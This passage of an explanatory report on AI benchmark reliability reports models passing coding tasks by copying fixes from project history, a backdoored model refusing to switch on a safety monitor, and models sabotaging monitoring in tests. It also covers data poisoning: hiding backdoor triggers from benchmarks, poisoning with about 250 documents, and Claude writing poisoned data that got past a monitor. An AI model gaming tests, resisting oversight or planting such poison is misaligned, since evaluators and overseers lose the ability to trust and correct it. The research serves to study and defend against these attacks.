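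Lax tests account for some of these passes, because OpenAI counted a task as broken if an incomplete fix could pass. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks) in it. Even if the model passed all of them, it would still have needed to pass at least 26 of the other 170 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 of the other 180 by the engineers' count, a success rate of 15% to 20%. The real rate was probably higher, since the model is unlikely to have solved every sound task.

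A model can reach such a rate partly by guessing, for instance by choosing a function name that fits the project's style. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe 27 tasks whose instructions they later corrected. Before the correction, every system had failed 18 of them, but each of the other 9 had been passed by at least one system, so it is sometimes possible to pass a task with faulty instructions. Systems could also have recalled missing details from memory, as happened in the Django case.

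Models passed some tasks by copying existing fixes. The startup Datacurve reviewed a sample of attempts on Pro, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's came from reading the fix in the project's version history. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. Dan and colleagues found that an unnamed frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of them, and the 114 it lost are worth almost 16 points. The 80.3% score belonged to another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and these findings don't show how many of its passes were copied.

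Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and released the remaining 642 as a new version in October 2026. They added any requirements that the tests checked but the instructions left out. An engineer who had not seen the original task then had to solve it from the new text alone. They also cut off the models' internet access. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the new set, and each task was solved by at least one system.

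This is good evidence that faulty tasks had caused many of the earlier failures, but it doesn't rule out contamination. The original fixes were public before developers trained the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't address memorisation. The 480 also isn't comparable to OpenAI's 30% as a measure of broken tasks, because it includes many tasks whose only change was to the files that run the tests.

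### The software around the model

Programmers call the software around a coding model a scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. When OpenAI dropped Verified, less than a point separated the top two companies' scores.

The choice of scaffold can reverse a ranking. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the same simple scaffold. Claude scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, whereas the developers had reported 53.4% for Claude and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. The scaffold explains only part of the change. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, it scored 54.7%, still 3 points below the published figure.

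A company's own scaffold doesn't always help its model. Vals AI recorded 82.6% for GPT-5.5 on Verified in a minimal scaffold and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The choice of scaffold may also matter less for stronger models. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds each on the repaired version of Pro. Each model's best and worst results differed by 0.9 and 1.7 points for the two stronger models, and by 7.5 points for the weakest.

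Companies do not always run the same tasks either. Because of technical problems, OpenAI left out 23 of Verified's 500 tasks when it tested o3. This omission could change a score by a few points at most, but leading models are often only a few points apart.

### Whether OpenAI's motives matter

OpenAI competes with the companies whose models these benchmarks rank, and it had something to gain from both decisions. METR notes that Anthropic's models had led Verified for most of its history. OpenAI was ahead on Pro when it made its recommendation, with GPT-5.2 Codex at 56.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 52% in AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* table. By the time OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3%, while Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives OpenAI's result as 58.6%.

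The motive for the first decision looks weak. According to *State of Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, a difference of four or five tasks. OpenAI was also discrediting a benchmark it had helped create, and it named its own model among those that had memorised answers.

The motive was stronger in July, but by then others had found similar problems. In May, Datacurve had estimated that Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark at the time, and GPT-5.5 ranked first on it. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro in June because models were copying solutions. Anthropic, whose models did well on both benchmarks, had also screened the benchmarks for memorised problems, as *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes. The most persuasive confirmation comes from Scale AI, which had good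 reason to defend Pro, its own benchmark, but changed or removed two-thirds of the public tasks.

So the flaws were real whatever OpenAI's reasons for looking, but its interests could have influenced which ones it found. The February audit started from tasks that OpenAI's own o3 had trouble with, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered OpenAI's scores. Checking for this bias would require a list of the tasks that the reviewers rejected, but Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either audit.

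## What data poisoning does to an evaluation

Data poisoning is deliberate, unlike the faults in SWE-bench, which as far as anyone knows were accidental, so an attacker can plan around the evaluation. They might tie the unwanted behaviour to a trigger that no benchmark item contains, so that the score stays normal. They might offer developers a poisoned dataset that raises benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. Or they might corrupt the benchmark itself, so that wrong answers earn marks.

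### A trigger that no item contains

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. Someone trains a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests the wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, a short, odd phrase (the trigger) precedes the question, and the model learns to agree with the user instead. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, stays at about 88%, as it would have been without the poisoned examples. The attack success rate, the share of questions containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted, is close to 100%.

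Benchmarks measure a model's accuracy only on clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger for a backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that make AI agents pass on private data. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, yet the backdoored models scored less than 1% below the originals on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

How likely a test is to expose a backdoor depends on how often the trigger turns up. If it occurs in a share q of all inputs, a test of n random inputs contains no trigger at all with probability

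(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

If a trigger occurs in one input in a million, a test of 10,000 inputs has a probability of e^(−0.01), or about 99%, of not including it. The test would need about 3 million inputs to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. A single occurrence would hardly be enough to reveal the poisoning, because one odd answer among 10,000 lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points and looks like an ordinary mistake.

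A high score should therefore barely change an evaluator's estimate of whether a model has a backdoor. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one with this trigger, and would certainly recognise the behaviour if it appeared. A clean result on 10,000 inputs lowers that estimate only to 9.9%. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would receive the trigger about 100 times daily.

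Even this calculation overstates the odds of finding a backdoor, because it assumes that triggers turn up at random. An attacker can choose a phrase that nobody else would type and enter it when it suits them. Random sampling would then miss the backdoor however large the test. A secret or newly written benchmark would miss it too, because the model can behave well on questions it has never seen.

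The argument assumes that the behaviour never appears without its trigger, but real backdoors can activate without it. In the experiments on leaking data, between 0.1% and 1.2% of ordinary queries set off the backdoor by accident. At 0.1%, a test of 10,000 inputs would include about 10 such cases. The evaluator would have to look for them, though, because a benchmark that checks only the final answer wouldn't detect that the agent had also sent someone's data elsewhere.

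A trigger can also set off a wider range of behavior than the attacker taught the model. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained to write insecure code after a trigger also became misaligned on subjects unrelated to code, but only when the trigger was present. A misaligned model behaves in harmful or deceptive ways that its developer did not want.

### How many documents an attacker needs

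Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, and some experiments used 0.1%. If that were true, large models would be very hard to poison. In a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, which has 5.9 trillion tokens, 0.1% is about 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because it is harmless and easy to measure. They detected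 gibberish using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at all four model sizes and raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes didn't change the result.

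These 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, less than a third of one copy of the MATH test set. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models needed around a hundred copies of that test before their scores rose sharply. This kind of backdoor probably takes far less data because it is one simple association repeated 250 times, while the models in the MATH experiment had to memorise thousands of different solutions.

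Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned model performed about as well as one fine-tuned without poison.

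The well-known figure of 250 comes from tests of a single behaviour, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. Anthropic, which took part in the study, writes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code. Earlier researchers had found those behaviours harder to instil than gibberish. The experiment also stopped at the end of pretraining, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

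### Poisoned data that developers want to use

Many developers look for datasets that will improve their benchmark results. Attackers can exploit this by making poisoned datasets that raise scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*.

The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks: answering MMLU questions, judging whether tweets were positive or negative, and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. They poisoned between 2% and 10% of the source examples, depending on the task. They tested each model on each task in five scenarios, which differed in which data the attacker controlled and how the developer used that data. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%.

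In the simplest scenario, the attacker controlled only training data and the benchmark was genuine. Scores rose by between 2.3 and 37.3 points. The poison itself probably contributed little to this rise, because at least 90% of the examples were sound and training on sound examples of a task usually improves performance on it. The improvement can therefore be real, and testing the model on new questions of the same kind would confirm it, even though the model also has a backdoor.

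Wu and colleagues also poisoned benchmark test items and imagined a developer who has a language model write new training examples based on them, then removes any that resemble the originals too closely. Something like the first step happened by accident with Soofi S, whose training data included paraphrased GPQA questions. If someone had poisoned GPQA beforehand, some of the poison might have ended up in that data.

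The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time after rewriting and filtering. Rewriting removed some kinds of trigger almost completely, but not those that were part of a question's meaning or layout, which a paraphrase tends to preserve. The similarity filter didn't help much, because a rewritten question can differ enough to pass while keeping the trigger.

Two other filters also failed. One flagged questions that a language model could not predict well. The other flagged examples on which a model still had a high loss after two rounds of training on the poisoned data. Both work only if poisoned examples look unusual, but these looked more predictable than the clean ones. The loss filter had an AUC of 0.03 on MMLU and 0.00 on the other two tasks, so flagging low losses instead would have separated poisoned from clean examples nearly perfectly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering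 in the opposite direction may work. Attackers might adapt, but this version of the attack is much easier to detect than the filters' failure suggests.

The experiments have other limits. The models were tiny compared with frontier systems, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. When they poisoned preference data, which are used to train a model to favor the better of two answers, the attack success rate never exceeded 30%. They also didn't test whether any developer would adopt the data. Developers have a reason to use a dataset that raises scores, but they may also care who made it.

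### Corrupted questions and answer keys

Poisoning a benchmark's test items can carry a backdoor into training, and it also changes which answers are scored as correct. In the MMLU experiment, 5% of the items in the poisoned test contained the trigger and had a wrong answer in the key. A model that knew every answer would score 95% and rank lower on a leaderboard than the two models that had trained directly on this test, which scored 99.0% and 99.8%. Those scores are possible only if the two models gave the attacker's wrong answer on most of the poisoned items.

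Most of their improvement was ordinary score inflation from training on the test. But a corrupted answer key also affects the scores of models that have never seen it. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen scored 61.3% on the genuine MMLU test and 58.7% on the poisoned one. The drop is about what one would expect if Qwen lost only the marks on the altered items.

An attacker who controls both the training data and the test can inflate scores without putting any of the backdoor training examples in the test. Wu and colleagues added the same cue to both. The models learned to use the cue during training, and using it raised their test scores. Qwen's MMLU score rose from 62.8% to 99.2%, even though the developer in this scenario had kept the training and test items separate. A search for copied test questions would therefore find none. The result resembles distributional contamination, since the models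 had learned a shortcut that works on one benchmark, but here someone had created the shortcut deliberately.

Corrupted items can do harm even if nobody trains a model on them. Wu and colleagues describe work by Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno (2026) on coding agents that modify their own prompts and software. Poisoned benchmarks led these agents to produce vulnerable code, although the underlying models had not changed.

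An honest mistake can distort a score in the same way as a planted one. In SWE-bench Pro, a correct solution failed because a project's "is not one of" operator worked backwards and the tests matched that behaviour. Planted errors can be harder to find, because a malicious author can choose items that look plausible and avoid the ones that reviewers are most likely to check.

### Training data that pass inspection

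Tests are poor at revealing backdoors, so the obvious alternative is to inspect the training data. Developers screen their data for harmful content, usually with the help of language models. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in this defence at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned, and to get the data past a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude was allowed unlimited practice attempts against the monitor.

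According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each dataset had up to 5,000 examples and failed if the monitor flagged more than 10% of them or more than 100 in total. With enough attempts, Claude produced datasets that passed and still made the research model misaligned, mostly by hiding the lesson in fiction and role-play.

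One dataset consisted of questions and answers about a school of beekeeping in which the keeper interferes with the hive as little as possible. A model trained on it refused to switch on a safety monitor, which it described as a device for watching people's thoughts. In each example, the assistant properly answered a harmless question, so no single example contained anything for the monitor to flag. The harmful pattern appeared only across thousands of examples.

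These models misbehaved without a trigger, and the researchers found the misbehaviour because they tested for it, for instance by checking whether a model would sabotage a monitoring system or blame a colleague. A mathematics or coding benchmark would probably have missed it, because such benchmarks do not score this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic deliberately made the contest favour Claude, which had full access to the monitor and did not have to make its data resemble real training data. According to Infobae, the next experiment will be more realistic, and Claude's data will be only a small part of the total. The company never deployed the resulting models, and it describes screening as one of several defences.

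Diluting poisoned training data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They instructed Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, still answered in English. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

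They found the same kind of effect in three other settings. The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned data | Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Archaic bird names | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
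| Examples of gaming a grading script | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of digits with a white patch | Classifies other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with two features, the task (number lists) and the trigger (the name Michael). The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so either could account for the German. Training favours linking German to the task because that takes a smaller adjustment. This link has no visible effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. The clean data contain the same task without German, which makes the name the better explanation.

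They express this in a simple regression model, where the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, L is about 3% when there are 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

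The formula is better read as a possible explanation of the general pattern. The researchers chose its constants to illustrate that pattern, so the closeness of its 76% to the measured 72% isn't independent support. The formula also implies that poisoned data can never work well alone, but Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

The finding undermines a sensible way of vetting data, in which a developer might fine-tune a small model on each new dataset, test it, and accept the dataset if the test finds nothing bad. Michael's number lists would pass, and the backdoor would appear only after the developer had mixed the lists with other data. The final evaluation could also miss it unless it included the name.

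The increase in misaligned answers is the most worrying result in the table, but also the smallest. The trigger in that case was an instruction that openly asked the model to game the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions during training so that the model connects the bad behaviour with being asked for it and behaves well otherwise. Clarke and colleagues warn that the instruction can itself become the trigger for a backdoor that nobody intended.

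Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and an image classifier, on data they built for the purpose, and did not test pretraining. When they removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. As a possible defence, developers could similarly remove templates and labels that reveal where each example came from before combining datasets, though the researchers have not tested this.

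### How realistic the threat is

An attacker first has to get data into the training set. Anthropic thinks this has always been a bigger obstacle than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset. The backdoors in the gibberish experiment needed a far smaller share. But an attacker who relies on web crawlers can't be sure that a developer will collect the poisoned pages or keep them after filtering. Filters seem especially likely to remove documents that break off into random words, as those in the experiment did.

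Fine-tuning data are a smaller target, and poisoning them requires a different kind of access. Developers often buy them from contractors or download them from sites such as Hugging Face. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate a contractor, but say that researchers have done less work on whether this is feasible.

The poison's effect then has to last through the rest of training. Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that switched its language to German, then continued training the model on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. They say earlier findings were inconclusive on whether backdoors survive safety training. Training on human preferences may be harder to poison than ordinary fine-tuning. Besides the 30% ceiling in the BenchDoor experiments, Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data did not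 produce a backdoor that worked for all harmful requests.

Later training can also hide a problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. On the standard questions, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code data, it still occasionally gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. A developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that the second fine-tuning had removed the misalignment.

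None of these studies reports an outsider planting a backdoor in a frontier model in public use. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted documents to a finished chatbot. The shortage of confirmed cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare or difficult. It would be stronger evidence if tests were good at finding backdoors, or if more developers let outsiders search their training data.

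Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first. The defender can then inspect the data and the trained model, using methods the attacker didn't expect. But this advantage depends on knowing what to look for. Claude's beekeeping texts passed a monitor for harmful content, and a developer who tested Michael's number lists separately would have found no effect.

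Some defences test the model itself for a backdoor, without knowing the trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) uses the fact that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The defender trains the suspect model and a clean one on a new, harmless trigger and compares their losses. If the suspect model starts with a much lower loss, it probably already had a backdoor. The detection results come from a model with 1 billion parameters, and the comparison requires a clean model. A related method for removing backdoors cut attack success from 95–99% to under 1% for several kinds of trigger, with little damage to the model's writing. If these results hold for much larger models, this kind of check would be far more informative about backdoors than any benchmark score.

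Access is less of an obstacle if the attacker is an AI model that the developer already uses to produce training data. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos Preview lists poisoning the training data of future models among the ways the model might contribute to serious harm. In Balcells Obeso and colleagues' experiment, Claude wrote the poisoned data itself, but it was instructed to do so and had unlimited practice against the monitor. The result is therefore evidence about what such a model can do, but not about whether it would do it unasked.

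## Private, fresh and rewritten tests

Benchmark developers can control who sees their questions and when, but not what goes into a model's training data. They can hide the questions, replace them regularly, reword them, or keep the old ones and try to identify those that are still uncontaminated. Each remedy blocks some of the five routes by which answers reach a model, but nearly all the remedies make scores harder to check or to compare with earlier ones.

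### Marking the files

A canary string is easy to add to a benchmark. It can reveal that a model has trained on the benchmark, and it also lets developers prevent this by filtering out every document that contains the string. The filtering works only if developers run it and every copy of the benchmark keeps the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, had a canary string in its files, but parts of it still got into GPT-4's training data by mistake, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report.

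*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it computes and stores a set of numbers for each token, and it needs only these numbers to write its answer. A benchmark's creators could release the numbers and keep the text secret, so web crawlers would find no questions to collect.

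The numbers are specific to one model, so evaluators would have to translate them for every other model. Al-Lawati and colleagues hope this is possible because work has shown that different models represent information in similar ways. They would publish the answers as plain text, so a developer who wanted to cheat could probably train a model to produce those answers from the stored numbers. The method therefore looks more useful against accidental contamination than against cheating.

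### Keeping the questions private

A private test prevents direct contamination as long as it stays private. Angulo and colleagues stress that it does not prevent any of the other four types of contamination.

Privacy is also hard to maintain because testing a model requires showing it the questions. If the model runs on a company's servers, the evaluator has to send every question there. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating a test as leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model. This rule is strict because it applies even when a company promises not to train on the questions, but outsiders can't easily check such a promise.

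The rule comes from experience at Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, where hidden answers have leaked in unexpected ways. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps in place, so entrants could work out the labels from them. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data.

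Sculley and colleagues think that evaluators should rely more on competitions, in which many teams attempt a new task during the same limited period. They accept that nobody can later repeat the test under the same conditions, because they consider protection from leaks more important than reproducibility. As Kaggle staff, they also had an interest in promoting competitions.

Another problem with private tests is that an AI developer may have access to them. Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, from mathematicians and kept nearly all of the problems secret. OpenAI paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%. Some of the mathematicians had not known about the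 funding. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

*OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI ran its own test. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better scaffold or a different set of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap between the two scores isn't good evidence that OpenAI had trained on the test, because that would presumably have raised both. Mathematicians outside the two organisations couldn't investigate the gap because they couldn't see the problems.

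Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Some FrontierMath problems turned out to contain errors. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and report the broken ones, but users of a private benchmark have to rely on its owner to find and disclose errors.

### Whether private tests stay useful for longer

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models. If contamination were the main cause of saturation, private benchmarks should take longer to saturate than public ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones.

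They measured saturation by comparing the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S equals 1 if the top five models are tied, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as highly saturated if S was at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60.

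That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items instead of the full number. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-item test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The formula treats the test as if it had 100 items, which gives an S of about 0.78, so the test counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 items, the gap would be nearly five standard errors and S would be almost zero. When the researchers used the full number of items, the benchmarks' ranking by saturation stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in their original saturation band, out of five bands.

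The comparison of private with public benchmarks is weaker still, because only four of the 60 were private. Even if privacy cut the share of saturated benchmarks from 50% to 20%, a sample of four private benchmarks would still include at least two saturated ones about 18% of the time. Because the study looked at the leaderboards only once, it shows that the private benchmarks were about as saturated as the public ones, but not that they had become saturated at the same speed.

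Even a reliable finding of no difference could have several explanations. The simplest is real progress, since models that get better at mathematics will eventually do well on any mathematics test, including a private one. Private tests may also leak indirectly, for instance through the companies that receive the questions or the documents behind them. Finally, developers may train models on the kinds of task in a private test, which they can often learn about from its published description and sample questions.

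Akhtar and colleagues lean towards the last explanation, that repeated work towards a fixed target gradually brings the top scores together. They acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause, and that saturation is good news if the models have truly mastered the task.

New tests could help to separate these explanations. If the original authors wrote more questions in the same way, a model that had relied on leaked answers should score lower on them. Practice on the same kind of task would still help with the new questions, but probably less with a test of the same ability in a different format. Real improvement should raise scores on both.

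Keeping a test private is meant to prevent models from scoring well because they saw the questions in training, but it doesn't ensure that different models get different scores. If every leading model scores 98% on a private test, the test no longer helps anyone choose between them, but it may be excellent evidence that they can do the task.

### New questions

Some benchmarks deal with leaks by replacing their questions. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each was published, so evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. The LiveCodeBench paper reported in 2024 that one DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after the model's release than on older ones, which suggests it had trained on some of the older ones. LiveBench covers more subjects and takes many of its questions from recent competitions,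 research papers and news articles.

A new question can't have been in training data collected before anyone wrote it. But Al-Lawati and colleagues note that new questions soon end up in training data too, so this protection is temporary. An evaluator therefore has to check, for each model, whether the training data was collected before the question was written. The evaluator also has to check the date of the answer, because it can be older than the question, as in the earlier example of forecasting an election.

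Renewing a test takes a lot of work, since someone has to write and check every batch of questions. Faults can still get past those checks, as SWE-bench Pro showed. Renewal also makes it harder to follow progress over time. If the best score rises from 70% in March to 75% in September, models may have improved, or the September questions may have been easier.

An easier option is to write a program that generates new versions of a question, for example by changing the names and numbers. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the program so that anyone can produce a fresh test. They say this helps against direct, temporal and distributional contamination.

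The program may not protect against distributional contamination if developers can use it too. They could generate any number of practice questions and train on them. Olmo 3 became better at unseen murder mysteries after training on others from the same benchmark. Generated data can also contain accidental clues. In the radio telescope contest, the program that created the artificial signals stored numbers slightly less precisely than the real recordings did, which was enough to tell them apart.

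### Why a new version may be harder

Changing a question can change its difficulty, so a lower score on a new or reworded test doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old one, though people often assume it does. "1,703 minus 948" requires the same method as "17 minus 9" but gives more chances to make a mistake. A paraphrase may introduce or remove an ambiguity. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that rewording tends to make a benchmark less useful and alter its difficulty.

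This can happen even when researchers try to copy a test exactly. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. Sculley and colleagues point out that the models' ranking hardly changed, even though researchers had been tuning models to the old test for years. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

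A comparison group can show how much of a drop in score on a new test comes from greater difficulty. In the GSM1k study, the comparison group was people, who solved the new problems about as quickly as the old ones. Evaluators can also use models that can't have seen either version. Suppose a model suspected of contamination falls from 80% on the old test to 72% on the new one, while older models whose training ended before either test existed fall from 60% to 54%. Greater difficulty could then account for 6 of the 8 points, and the other 2 might reflect an inflated score on the old test.

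This calculation assumes that the harder questions lower every model's score by the same number of points, which is often untrue. Strong models may still solve the harder questions easily, while weak ones lose many points. Comparison models with similar scores on the new test are therefore best, but if the old test has been public for years, few such models will have been trained on neither version.

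### Selecting questions that are clean for every model

Evaluators can also keep an old benchmark and remove the questions that have leaked. Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, object that this changes the test and becomes unreliable when many questions have leaked. Their method instead slightly changes the numbers that represent a question inside the model, which is meant to steer it away from memorised answers. They report that this works well and does little harm to performance on clean questions. Hou and colleagues found that similar methods can produce a correct average despite errors on individual questions, and the same could be true here.

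Removing leaked questions is harder when a test compares several models, because each model may have seen different questions and a fair comparison needs a single set that is clean for all of them. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, developed a way to choose that set and limit the share of leaked questions in it.

Their method starts with text that is known to be in every model's training data. For each model, it scores how familiar this text looks, using a measure such as Min-K%++, and compares it with each test question:

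p = (1 + number of known items that look no more familiar than the question) / (1 + number of known items)

Suppose only one of 99 known items looks as unfamiliar to a model as the question being tested. Then p is 2/100, or 0.02, which is good evidence that the model hasn't seen the question. If p is 0.31 for a second model, that model may well have seen it. The method keeps the largest p-value across all the models, here 0.31, because one model's exposure is enough to spoil the question.

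It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical rule. An evaluator can keep r of n questions with a target contamination rate of α only if the r-th smallest of these largest p-values is no more than αr/n. For example, keeping 200 of 1,000 questions with at most 10% contamination requires the 200th smallest value to be 0.02 or less.

The rule is safe, but it discards more clean questions than it needs to. If a question had leaked to four models and their p-values were independent, all four would fall below 0.1 only once in 10,000 times, far less often than the rule allows for. Liu and colleagues use the larger p-values, which mostly come from leaked questions, to estimate how leaked questions behave, and adjust the threshold to match. In one experiment, this raised the share of clean questions that the method kept from 9.4% to 44.7%.

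They also tested a simpler method, which cleans the benchmark separately for each model and keeps only the questions that pass every time. In a simulation with four models and a target of 10%, 36.6% of the questions kept this way had leaked, compared with 3.8% for their own method. The simpler method fails because each guarantee applies to one model's full selection, and keeping only the overlap between selections can remove many clean questions while leaving most of the leaked ones.

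The guarantee applies to the average contamination rate over many uses of the method, so a particular selection can exceed the target. For the adjusted version, it holds only approximately unless the number of questions is large. It also requires the known items to resemble the leaked questions. Liu and colleagues suggest using the training portions of public benchmarks or sources that developers have disclosed, matched to the test by topic and length. But if a model saw those items 50 times and a leaked question only once, the question would look unfamiliar by comparison, and the method could wrongly count it as clean.

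The method needs token probabilities, so, like other detectors that do, it can't be used on many commercial models. The selected questions may also be unusually hard, since unusual wording tends to be less familiar to models. The ranking could still be fair because all the models would answer the same questions, but their scores wouldn't be comparable with results on the full benchmark.

### Problems nobody has solved

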